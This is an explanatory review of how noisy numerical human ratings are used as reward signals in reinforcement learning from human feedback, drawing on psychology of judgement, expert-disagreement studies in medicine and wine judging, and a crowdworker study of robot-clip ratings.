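# Noisy numerical ratings as a reward signal: why experts find absolute scores hard to give, and what the errors do to training

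## What a numerical rating is and how it becomes a reward

A numerical rating, or scalar rating, is a single number that a person gives to one piece of an AI system's behaviour, judged on its own, such as 7 out of 10 for a robot's attempt at a task. Researchers train systems on these ratings when nobody can write down a formula for success. People rate inconsistently, and the system learns from their inconsistency as well as their judgement. Many experiments on this problem replace people with programs that compute a correct score and then add artificial errors, so the experimenter knows exactly how wrong each rating is.

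Ratings are one kind of input to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that developers also use to tune chatbots. Comparisons, which are judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better but not by how much, are more common. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons are so dominant that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons.

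### A robot arm and a button

A person might watch three-second video clips of a robot arm trying to press a button on a table and score each clip from 0 to 10. A clip in which the arm swings away from the button gets a 1, and one in which the gripper stops just above it gets a 7. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with a simulated arm and human users in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*. Their users also scored from 0 to 10, but they rated whole attempts of 300 time steps instead of short clips. About 300 scores were enough to train good behaviour.

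The program that controls the arm is the agent. At each time step it receives an observation, such as joint angles or a camera image, and picks an action, such as a motor command. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A segment is a short stretch of the agent's behaviour. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a three-second clip is a segment of thirty observations and thirty actions.

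A reward is a number attached to a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a segment or a whole episode (one attempt from start to finish), often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward thirty steps away is multiplied by about 0.74. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible, so a robot arm can learn to take several steps that earn no reward on its way to the button.

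The true reward is whatever the rater is trying to report. In a simulated benchmark, it is a formula that the designers wrote, and experimenters can hide it from the agent during training and then use it to grade the result. With real people, nobody can look up the true reward, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues add that it may not exist when the judgement depends on taste. The "error" in a person's rating is therefore hard to determine, because one can measure how far two ratings differ but not how far either is from the truth.

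A simulated rater is a program that turns the true reward into ratings. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, built one that computes the discounted return of a segment of up to fifty steps, divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, and assigns each segment a score from 1 to 10 based on its bin. Liu and colleagues' "scripted teacher" maps the return of a whole episode linearly onto a scale from 0 to 10. Neither program makes random errors unless the experimenter adds them, but binning already loses a little information. If returns run from 0 to 50, segments with returns of 31 and 34 both get a 7.

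### From the rating to the reward

The simplest way to use a rating is as the reward itself. If the person scores the arm's last movement 7, the learning algorithm receives a reward of 7. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that add the human signal to the environment's reward and others that use it as the only reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, cite two early cases. Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO, learned from the reactions of the people there. An agent by Thomaz and Breazeal learned in a virtual kitchen, and its reward at each step was the sum of the human signal and the environment's reward.

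Using a person's ratings directly as the reward requires too many of them. A hundred hours of arm movement cont(at three seconds a clip) 120,000 clips, and rating them at four seconds each would take a person about 133 hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called the approach impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

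An older method is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2008) introduced on the game Tetris. It doesn't fit neatly into either using the signal directly or learning a reward from it. The trainer watches and signals approval or disapproval. The program adjusts the weights of its prediction in proportion to the difference between the signal it received and the one it predicted, then picks the action with the highest predicted signal. If the trainer gives no signal, the program makes no update, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

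So TAMER does fit a model of the trainer, but it leaves out the return. The agent maximises only the signal it expects for its next action, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long-term consequences into account. In the arm example, a 7 would mean "that was a good movement", whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would mean "that movement earned seven units towards the total".

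Knox and Stone's agent cleared about 66 lines by its third game, while the learners they listed for comparison, which had no trainer, cleared five or none at that stage. The best of those learners went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so Knox and Stone's agent learned faster but did not reach a higher final level. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game, and after fifteen minutes every agent had matched or beaten its trainer's average score.

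The route that most later work takes goes through a reward model, a function fitted to human feedback that predicts the reward of new behaviour. The person rates a sample of clips, the program fits the model to those ratings, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the model's predictions for every step, rated or not. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with comparisons, needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For ratings, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues fit the reward model by minimising a squared error:

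$$L(\hat r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\xi\in D}\Big(v(\xi)-\sum_{t\in\xi}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

Here *D* is the set of *n* rated segments, *v(ξ)* is the rating of segment *ξ*, and *r̂(s,a)* is the reward the model predicts for taking action *a* in state *s*. The inner sum is the segment's predicted return.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.2 for each of the thirty steps in a clip, which gives a predicted return of 6. The person rated the clip 7, so it adds 1 to the sum of squared errors. For another clip, the model predicts 5 and the person gave a 2, which adds 9. Squaring makes large misses count far more than small ones, whether the error came from the model or the rater.

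The rating does not show which of the thirty steps earned it. The 7 could be spread evenly across all of them or come entirely from the last five, when the gripper closed in on the button. The model can only learn which from other clips that contain similar steps. The loss also treats a rating as the sum of the rewards for each step, although a person probably judges the clip as a whole. If a clip ends after fifteen steps and still gets a 7, the model has to assign its steps twice as much reward on average. Using clips of equal length avoids this problem.

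A reward model can also learn from ratings without this loss. Liu and colleagues turn scores into comparisons between pairs of attempts. The attempt with the higher score counts as better, and the gap between the scores sets the confidence in that comparison. Three hundred scores give up to 44,850 pairs. Fitting a model to pairs requires a different formula.

### What a number adds to a comparison

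The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips. Write *R̂(A)* for the predicted return of clip A, that is, the same inner sum as above. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

If arm clips A and B have predicted returns of 7 and 5, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the person picks A. The program adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so it is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

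The formula uses only the difference between the two predicted returns, so returns of 7 and 5 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 0, or −93 and −95. Comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. The zero point can matter a good deal when episodes vary in length, because an agent that collects a small positive reward at every step gains by prolonging the episode.

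A rating, unlike a comparison, places a clip on a scale. Two clips in which the arm hits the table might score 1 and 2, and two in which it nearly presses the button might score 8 and 9. Comparing the clips within each pair would give the same result both times, one win for the better clip. The ratings also show that both clips in the first pair are poor.

Numerical ratings also show how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One fixes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same size. In their numerical example, one model wins on two prompts by 0.2 each and a rival wins on a single prompt by 100. Counting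 wins picks the first model, although the rival's total advantage is far larger. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always select the most preferred of the available models.

For close calls, Bradley-Terry can estimate how much better one clip is from how often people choose it, since they choose a much better clip more reliably than a slightly better one. This fails in the spelling case, where both frequencies are already near 100%. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real datasets typically hold just one comparison for each pair of answers, which leaves no frequency to observe.

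The proof shows that comparisons lack the information, but not that a 0 to 10 rating contains it. Whitfill and Slocum themselves reject ordinary rating scales because a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully one fifth as good as a 5. They instead asked people how much they would pay for an improvement. The squared-error loss treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, even if the rater did not mean them to be equal.

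*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. A rating with eleven possible values could provide up to about 3.5 bits, which puts a rough limit on the gain from using ratings instead of comparisons. Rating errors reduce that figure, and which of the two makes the better signal depends largely on how much they reduce it.

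### Random and systematic error

Suppose the right score for a clip of the arm is 7. One rater sees the clip five times, mixed in among others, and gives it 6, 8, 7, 9 and 5, which average 7. The differences from 7 are random error, which averages to zero over many ratings of the same thing. A second rater gives the clip 5, 6, 5, 4 and 5, which average 5. The two-point shortfall is systematic error, which does not average out.

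The second rater looks better on a test of consistency but is further from the truth, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct that. A single rating from the first rater is typically off by about 1.4 points, and the average of a hundred by about 0.14, provided the errors are independent. The average of a hundred ratings from the second rater is still two points too low. This matters for training with a squared-error loss because the prediction that minimises the loss for repeated ratings of one clip is their average. With enough data, a reward model would learn 7 from the first rater and 5 from the second.

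A rater who is two points too harsh on everything still keeps the clips in the right order, but a rater whose standards drift over time does not. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less praise later. If the arm deserves a 4 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday, a trainer who is generous at first and then comes to expect more might give it a 5 both times, and the ratings would show no progress despite the arm's large improvement. Knox and Stone conceded in 2009 that they had not tested the claim experimentally, though they cited some evidence from the Cobot work that people's reward signals shift. Fatigue and other causes of rating error can be systematic too.

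### Two meanings of "expert"

The word "expert" causes some confusion in this literature. It often means a skilled person. Metz, Lindner and colleagues describe human experts who use their knowledge of an environment to guide an agent through it. For the arm, this might be an engineer who has watched thousands of such attempts.

In simulation studies an expert is usually a program. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues define their expert policy as the one that maximises the true reward, and in practice they use several agents they had already trained on the task. For the arm, that would be a controller that can press the button. In the experiments these programs supply demonstrations and corrections, while the ratings come from the benchmark's reward formula. The researchers also explored a variant in which the rating depends on the expert program. In that variant, a segment scores well if it falls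 only slightly short of the return that the program's estimates predict. They acknowledge that their expert policies may not be optimal.

An expert policy with fixed estimates always gives a segment the same score, but an engineer may not. Good results with programmed expert feedback are therefore no evidence that skilled people can rate consistently. Studies with real people don't always use skilled raters either. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description before they started, and Knox and Stone designed TAMER for trainers with no technical background.

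## Why absolute scores are hard to give, even for experts

Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback often state in a single sentence that people find it hard to give numerical scores. Few cite evidence, and the evidence they cite tends not to fully support the claim. Psychologists have studied the problem for about a century, and their work explains the difficulty much better.

### What the reinforcement-learning papers cite

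Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) introduce *DQN-TAMER*, which combines TAMER with learning from the environment's own reward. They argue that fine-grained scores are hard to give because the person has to understand the task well and judge the agent quantitatively and objectively. They therefore let their trainers signal only good or bad.

Arakawa and colleagues support the claim that absolute scores are hard to give with one citation, a study of questionnaires by Preston and Colman (2000). In it, 149 people rated a shop or restaurant they had recently visited on scales of 2 to 11 points and one of 101 points. The scales with two, three or four points did worst on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best. When they filled in the questionnaire again, their answers tended to be less consistent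 on scales with more than ten points. The study is therefore evidence against very fine scales, but also against the two-point scale that Arakawa and colleagues chose.

Two other groups who chose good-or-bad feedback say it is easier to give than scores, but cite no source. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), whose system *MTIRL* pools feedback from several trainers, argue that scoring puts more pressure on people than just deciding whether the agent took the best action. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), who tested their method *FRESH* on two Atari video games, call it "relatively easier" to judge an action good or bad than to assign a number. This is plausible, but deciding whether an action was the best, as Guo and colleagues' trainers must, isn't always simple, because it requires knowing what the alternatives would have led to. Someone who can't tell whether a robot arm should have approached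 a button from the left or the right can still see that the attempt went fairly well and give it a 7.

Christiano and colleagues reported that people found comparisons easier to provide than absolute scores "in some domains". *CueLearner* (2025) repeats the claim without that qualification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that comparisons are less biased and more consistent than ratings, and cites Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), who argued against rating questionnaires in studies of computer users.

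In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) argue for comparisons mainly because numerical reward functions are hard to design, which is a different problem from giving scores. Ratings of several attempts imply a ranking, which holds more information than a single comparison, but Wirth and colleagues consider it unclear whether an expert can convey the extra information reliably.

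In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), however, participants who rated simulated agents generally did not find it hard. Their reports are some evidence of how much effort rating takes but little evidence of how accurate the scores are, since a person can feel sure of a 7 and give the same clip a 5 the next week.

### Why the same clip gets different scores

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that an object does not make the same impression every time a person sees it. Each viewing of a clip produces an impression somewhere on the person's internal scale, and over many viewings the impressions form a bell curve around an average. A person who compares two clips draws one impression from each curve and chooses the higher. The probability that clip A wins is then

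$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average impression of each clip, *σ* is the spread of its impressions, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two impressions. *Φ*, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model has a similar structure, but it uses a slightly different curve and has no correlation term.

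Suppose clips A and B make average impressions of 7 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the two impressions vary independently, someone comparing the clips will pick A 84% of the time. If they instead rated each clip separately, without rounding, A would get the higher rating just as often. So random error in people's impressions does not by itself make ratings worse than comparisons.

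Comparisons have an advantage when something affects both impressions alike. A rater in a bad mood may see both clips as worse than usual, but comparing them cancels the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two impressions, the person picks A 92% of the time. The effect of mood doesn't cancel if the same person rates clip A on a bad day and clip B on a good one.

Rating a clip also takes a step that picking the better of two clips doesn't. The person has to turn their impression into a number, which requires a boundary between a 6 and a 7. Warren Torgerson extended Thurstone's model in 1958 to include these boundaries, and allowed them to vary from one judgement to the next. An impression of 6.4 could then become a 6 in the morning and a 7 in the afternoon.

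### How many levels people can tell apart

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which people received one item at a time from a series that varied in a single respect, such as the pitch of a tone, and had to identify it. Listeners almost never made a mistake with two or three tones, but they often mixed them up when there were five or more. Adding further tones did not increase the information in their answers, which levelled off at about 2.5 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of six tones without error conveys about 2.5 bits.

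People's judgments carried at most 2.3 bits of information about loudness, 1.9 about saltiness and 3.25 about the position of a pointer on a line. The average across the studies Miller collected was 2.6 bits, which he equated to about 6.5 distinguishable levels, with a range from 3 to 15. A ten-point scale could carry 3.3 bits if people used every number equally often and made no errors, so Miller's average falls 0.7 bits short. People would still use all ten numbers, but neighbouring numbers would overlap, and a clip rated 7 might be no better than one rated 6.

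Listeners reach this limit because they have trouble attaching the right label to a tone on its own, not because they can't hear the differences between tones. When Irwin Pollack, who ran the experiments on pitch, spread the tones over a much wider range, listeners hardly improved. People who hear two tones in quick succession can detect far smaller differences than the ones that confused Pollack's listeners.

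People can distinguish more categories when what they judge varies in several respects, as robot behaviour does. When Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a sound together, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 150 categories. Someone watching a robot arm can tell a slow, accurate movement from a fast, clumsy one, but a single score from 0 to 10 can't record that difference. The rater has to decide how to weigh speed against accuracy before giving a number, and may weigh them differently next time.

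Miller's limit is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference. It doesn't by itself favour comparisons, since even the 1.9 bits for saltiness is nearly twice the one bit that a single comparison can provide. The limit may also be too high for ratings of behaviour, because listeners in these experiments could learn the correct label for each tone, but nobody can tell a rater the correct score for a clip.

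### Judging against what came before

Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater offered an explanation for the limit in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). In their model, people have no lasting memory of what a 3 or a 7 looks like. They judge how much the current item differs from the previous one and add that difference to the previous answer. In simplified form:

$$R_n=F_{n-1}+\frac{D_n}{\lambda}+\varepsilon$$

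*R*ₙ is the person's response to item *n*, and *F*ₙ₋₁ is the correct answer for the item before it, which the experimenter has announced. *D*ₙ is the perceived difference between the two items, and *λ* is the difference the person treats as one step on the scale. The last term is random error, which grows with the range of answers available. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the person answers 6. In the full model, *D*ₙ also includes traces of earlier differences.

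People who rate behaviour aren't told the correct answer after each clip. If they judged each clip only by comparing it with the one before, they would have to start from their own last rating, so each error would carry over into the next. With an independent error of one point per judgement, their ratings would typically be five points off after 25 clips. Real raters surely do better than that, because the ends of the scale limit how far their ratings can drift and they remember some of the best and worst clips. Scott Brown and colleagues argued in 2009 that purely relative models can't account for all the findings on absolute identification.

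Donald Laming, a psychologist at Cambridge, took the relative view further in *Human Judgment* (2004). He argued that every judgement is a comparison of one thing with another, and that these comparisons are little better than "more", "less" or "about the same". On this view, a person who gives a clip a 7 must have compared it with something, perhaps the last clip, the best clip so far or what they expected to see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly argues that absolute feedback generally depends on some policy as an implicit baseline, and that comparisons make the baseline explicit and easier to control.

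People who use the previous item as a standard may push their next rating away from the previous one, which is called the contrast effect. A clip that deserves a 6 might get a 5 after an excellent clip and a 7 after a terrible one. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in people who rated game-playing agents.

In finance, Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue (2018) found that even experienced investors considered a company's earnings news less impressive if the previous day's earnings surprise had been good, and more impressive if it had been bad. The effect was strong enough to distort share prices. This is only indirect evidence about individuals, because share prices reflect many people's trades and the study didn't collect ratings.

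Ramesh and colleagues list a 2006 study of gymnastics judging by Lysann Damisch, Thomas Mussweiler and Henning Plessner among their examples of contrast effects, but the study also found the opposite effect, which psychologists call assimilation. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts who followed a strong performance tended to get higher scores. In an experiment with trained judges, scores moved towards the previous gymnast's score when the judges believed that both gymnasts were on the same team, and away from it when they believed that the teams were different.

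Laboratory experiments also find effects in both directions. In the findings that Stewart, Brown and Chater set out to explain, answers shift towards the previous item and away from earlier ones. Anyone correcting ratings for the influence of earlier clips would first have to find out the direction of that influence.

### Uneven steps and the lack of a unit

Raters also adapt their scale to the whole set of items they see. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, a rating is a compromise between two tendencies: to place an item according to where it lies between the worst and the best in the set, and to use each number about equally often.

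Suppose the quality of a set of robot clips runs from 0 to 10, one clip has a quality of 3, and the two habits count equally. The first habit alone would give the clip a 3. If 70% of the clips are worse, the second habit would give it a 7, and the average is 5. If only 10% are worse, the second habit would give it a 1, and the average is 2. The same clip's rating can therefore differ by three points depending on the other clips in the set.

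When most clips in a set are poor, experts spread small differences between bad attempts over several points at the lower end of the scale. Agents produce such sets early in training. The step from 3 to 4 may then represent a much smaller improvement than the step from 8 to 9, and the sizes of the steps change again as the agent improves.

Reward has no units that people can learn and check, as length and temperature do. Wirth and colleagues describe the problems this causes for engineers who write reward functions. In a cancer-treatment problem, the designer wants to avoid a patient's death no matter what, but an infinitely negative reward breaks standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. When a task has several goals, the designer also has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others, which they may not know. People who rate on a scale from 0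 to 10 run into both problems. If a rater has already given a 0 to an attempt that missed the button, they can't give a lower score to a later attempt that breaks the table.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein tested what happens when people have to choose their own unit. They asked 899 adults eligible for jury service to read about companies that had harmed someone. Participants agreed fairly well when they rated how outrageous the conduct was on a bounded scale, but the punitive damages they set in dollars varied enormously. Much of this variation arose because people translated the same degree of indignation into different amounts of money. A numbered scale with fixed ends reduces this problem, but each rater still has to decide what counts as a 7.

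It can also be unclear what the number should measure. A person who scores a single action may be rating its immediate effect or its long-term consequences. Wirth and colleagues point out that judging long-term consequences is demanding because the expert has to know where each action leads. They consider whole attempts the least demanding to compare because the expert can see how they turned out, and the same reasoning should apply to ratings.

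### Eye specialists who agree on the order

Some of the clearest evidence on experts comes from the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in premature babies that can cause blindness. Doctors examine images of the retina and, in effect, rate the vessels on a three-point scale: normal, "pre-plus" or "plus disease". Plus disease is a degree of widening and twisting that often calls for treatment, and pre-plus falls between that and normal.

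In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six specialists, each with at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease, judged the same 34 images in two ways. When they sorted the images into three categories, their average agreement was 0.27 on the weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements. Agreement between individual pairs of experts ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The experts also compared images two at a time, and the researchers used the Elo method from chess to turn each expert's choices into a ranking. These rankings correlated at 0.84 on average, and at 0.74 or higher for every pair of experts.

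The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 exaggerates the weakness of the ratings. Kappa falls when one expert is consistently stricter than the others, but this does not affect a correlation between rankings. A ranking can also draw on many comparisons per image (34 images form 561 possible pairs), so some of the random error averages out. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues averaged the classifications across experts, the resulting order was nearly the same as the order from comparisons (a correlation of 0.92), even though individual experts disagreed about the categories.

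A companion paper with the same main title explains where most of the disagreement came from. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) compared eight specialists' classifications with a reference diagnosis and again found an average kappa of only 0.30. When they ordered the images by severity, they saw that each expert had a consistent bias, which fitted the idea that each had their own cut points for pre-plus and plus disease. If severity ran from 0 to 100, and one doctor's two upper categories began at 30 and 60 while another's began at 45 and 80, the doctors would disagree about images at 40 and 70 even if they ranked every image in the same order.

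Campbell and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which a score depends only on the image and the expert. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in a set of 100 images and 66% in the set of 34, leaving the rest to other kinds of error. The choice of images also mattered. Experts matched the reference diagnosis on 80% to 94% of the larger set but only 29% to 79% of the smaller one.

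Cut points also move over time. Another paper titled *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*, this one on diagnostic trends, compared specialists' classifications of the same images in 2007 and 2016. The two groups ranked the images by severity almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but the later group gave higher scores on average and diagnosed disease at milder stages. A model trained on both sets of labels would receive conflicting scores for the same images, with no sign that the standard had changed. The later specialists agreed no better with one another, with an average kappa of 0.22 compared with 0.36 for the earlier group.

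### The same professional on two occasions

Experts also give different scores to the same item on different occasions. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein call this "occasion noise" and distinguish it from "level noise", the difference in average harshness between professionals. When a reward model is trained on one person's ratings, occasion noise is mostly random error, while that person's harshness is systematic.

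Wine competitions offer a direct test, because judges give numerical scores and can't see the bottle. At the California State Fair, Robert Hodgson had judges taste three samples from the same bottle, hidden among other wines. In results he published in 2008, only about 10% of the judges consistently placed the identical samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one sample a bronze-medal score and another a gold-medal score. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

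Kahneman and three co-authors described two other cases in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. Software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. Pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. The developers were estimating in hours, so their inconsistency shows that a familiar unit does not make absolute judgements reliable.

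### What expertise improves

Training can raise the limit Miller described, at least for some kinds of judgement. Miller mentioned that musicians with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, compared with about six for most people. Pennie Dodds and colleagues reported in 2011 that, with practice, ordinary people became substantially better at identifying line lengths and pitches, but not loudness. Ramesh and colleagues note that awareness and experience may also weaken contrast effects.

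Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition when their environment is regular enough to learn and they get prompt feedback on their judgements. Weather forecasters have both, and can become very well calibrated, because they state a numerical probability of rain and find out the next day whether it rained. People who rate an agent's behaviour usually get no such feedback. An experienced engineer may notice that a robot arm is about to stall when a novice would not, and so rank two clips correctly more often, but that experience doesn't help the engineer decide whether the better clip is a 7 or an 8.

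Ordering items well does not always require much expertise, either. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues asked expert and non-expert graders, including two who were not physicians, to compare images from the larger set. The graders' rankings correlated at 0.97 on average.

Anchored scales try to give raters a fixed standard for absolute scores. Each anchor describes or illustrates a particular score, so raters can compare a new item with the anchor instead of with the previous item. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall developed such scales for judging nurses in 1963. Head nurses wrote examples of behaviour, other head nurses checked which quality each example illustrated, and the researchers kept the examples whose desirability people agreed on. The scale values of these examples had a reliability above 0.97, but that figure doesn't cover ratings of actual nurses. Later reviews of anchored scales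 in workplaces found that they often did little better than simpler formats.

Explicit criteria seem to help in eye disease too. According to *Use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, a narrative review, a second examiner in a major treatment trial disagreed with the first about "threshold" retinopathy in only 12% of cases. Threshold disease is defined partly by a count of how much of the retina's circumference is affected, which requires less judgement than a general impression of severity. It also requires plus disease, which specialists had long judged against a standard photograph showing the minimum widening and twisting that qualifies. Even with that shared photograph, the specialists in the 2016 studies set different cutoffs for plus disease.

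## How consistent people are when they rate learning agents

Wine judges and pathologists often contradict their own earlier scores. Two groups of researchers have tested how consistently people rate learning agents. One group showed raters the same robot clips twice, and the other varied which agent people watched just before the one they scored. Both recruited crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

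### One hundred robot clips, shown twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, filmed a humanoid robot trying to press a green button. A partly trained controller chose the actions, and the robot pressed the button in three of its six attempts. The attempts gave 100 three-second clips, each showing a single action, a move of about four or five centimetres left, right, forwards, backwards or down. The researchers picked an easy task so that confusion about it would not add to the rating errors.

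The study recruited 90 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of them called each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After clip 100, the same 100 clips played again in the same order. Nobody told the workers about the repeat, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice it.

The workers who rated clips as good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips on average. Those who used the 0 to 10 scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2%. Their two scores were within one point of each other for 58.2% of the clips and within two points for 77.7%, which is not significantly different from the good-or-bad result. Yu and colleagues conclude that numerical ratings are no longer at a disadvantage once small mismatches are allowed.

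Even 76.3% is not very high for such a simple task. A group in which half the workers never changed an answer and the other half clicked at random would average 75%, so the average could hide large differences between careful and careless workers.

### How much agreement luck would produce

A tolerance of two points makes it easier for a rater's two scores to agree by chance. Someone who first gave a clip a 5 counts as consistent if they later give it anything from 3 to 7, which is five of the eleven possible scores. Yu and colleagues report agreement without correcting for chance, so the chance figures below come from a separate calculation.

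The calculation assumes a rater who ignores the clips and uses every value equally often. Two ratings from 0 to 10 then have 121 equally likely combinations. The ratings match in 11 of these, differ by one point in 20, and differ by two in 18. The last column shows where the workers' agreement falls between chance and perfect agreement.

| What counts as agreement | Observed | Chance (own calculation) | Progress from chance to perfect (own calculation) |
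|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, same answer | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

On these assumptions, the argument for tolerating two points still holds, and the numerical ratings even come out slightly ahead. But this depends heavily on people using the whole scale. A rater who ignored the clips and picked at random among the scores from 3 to 7 would repeat the exact score 20% of the time, come within one point 52% of the time and come within two points 76% of the time. Those figures are close to the ones in the table.

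The workers probably weren't doing this, since their average scores covered a wide range. Still, a proper correction would have to use the scores each worker favoured. The same goes for the good-or-bad answers, because a worker who calls 80% of clips good would match their own earlier answers 68% of the time by chance. Converting each numerical score to good or bad before counting matches would also be fairer, because both groups would face the same test.

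The agreement rates also give a rough idea of how large the errors are. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the exact match rate of 25.2% would imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points per rating, while the rate for matches within two points would imply about 1.45. The two estimates differ because large disagreements were more common than a bell curve predicts. In 22% of cases, the second score was at least three points away from the first. A mix of careful and careless workers could produce this pattern, as could occasional lapses of attention.

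### Drift and disagreement between raters

Some of the inconsistency came from workers who became more generous or stricter overall. Yu and colleagues counted a shift if a worker's average changed between the two sessions by more than half a point on the 0 to 10 scale, or by more than 0.05 for good-or-bad answers. Of the 45 workers who gave numbers, 41 shifted, compared with 33 of the 45 who answered good or bad. In both groups, more workers shifted up than down.

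Knox and Stone expected trainers to become stricter as an agent improves. Here the second session showed exactly the same behaviour, so any change in the ratings came from the workers. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple.

They also used a statistical test to compare each worker's first hundred ratings with the second hundred. The two sets differed significantly for 27 of the 45 workers who gave numbers and for 15 of the 45 who answered good or bad. This does not necessarily mean that numbers make people drift more, because a finer scale also records smaller shifts. A worker whose opinion of a clip slips from 8 to 7 would probably call it good both times. The test also doesn't match clips between the two sets, so it would miss a worker who gave the same mix of scores to different clips.

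The workers differed from one another even more. On average, a worker who gave numbers had a significantly different pattern of ratings from 37 of the 44 others in the group (84%), compared with about 26 of 44 (58%) for good-or-bad answers. They all watched the same clips, so the differences must come from the raters, although the test can't distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids extreme scores.

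### Time taken and usefulness for learning

Numerical ratings took hardly any longer than good-or-bad answers. The average worker finished 200 clips in 29 minutes and 56 seconds with numbers and in 29 minutes and 22 seconds with good-or-bad answers, a difference of less than a fifth of a second per clip. Time is a crude measure of effort, but the result fits *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, where participants generally reported that rating was not hard.

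A consistent rater can still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues also checked how well the ratings matched what a learning algorithm needs. They started from *Q(s,a)*, the return one can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy from then on. From this they computed three targets:

- the advantage, *Q(s,a) − V(s)*, where *V(s)* is the expected return from the situation as a whole, which a method called COACH uses;
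- the value of the action divided by the sum of the values of all available actions, which they associate with TAMER;
- the rank of the action among the alternatives, which they associate with policy shaping, a method that treats feedback as evidence about which action is right.

They found no significant difference between numerical and good-or-bad ratings in their correlation with any of the three. The *p*-values were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75, and a value below 0.05 normally counts as significant.

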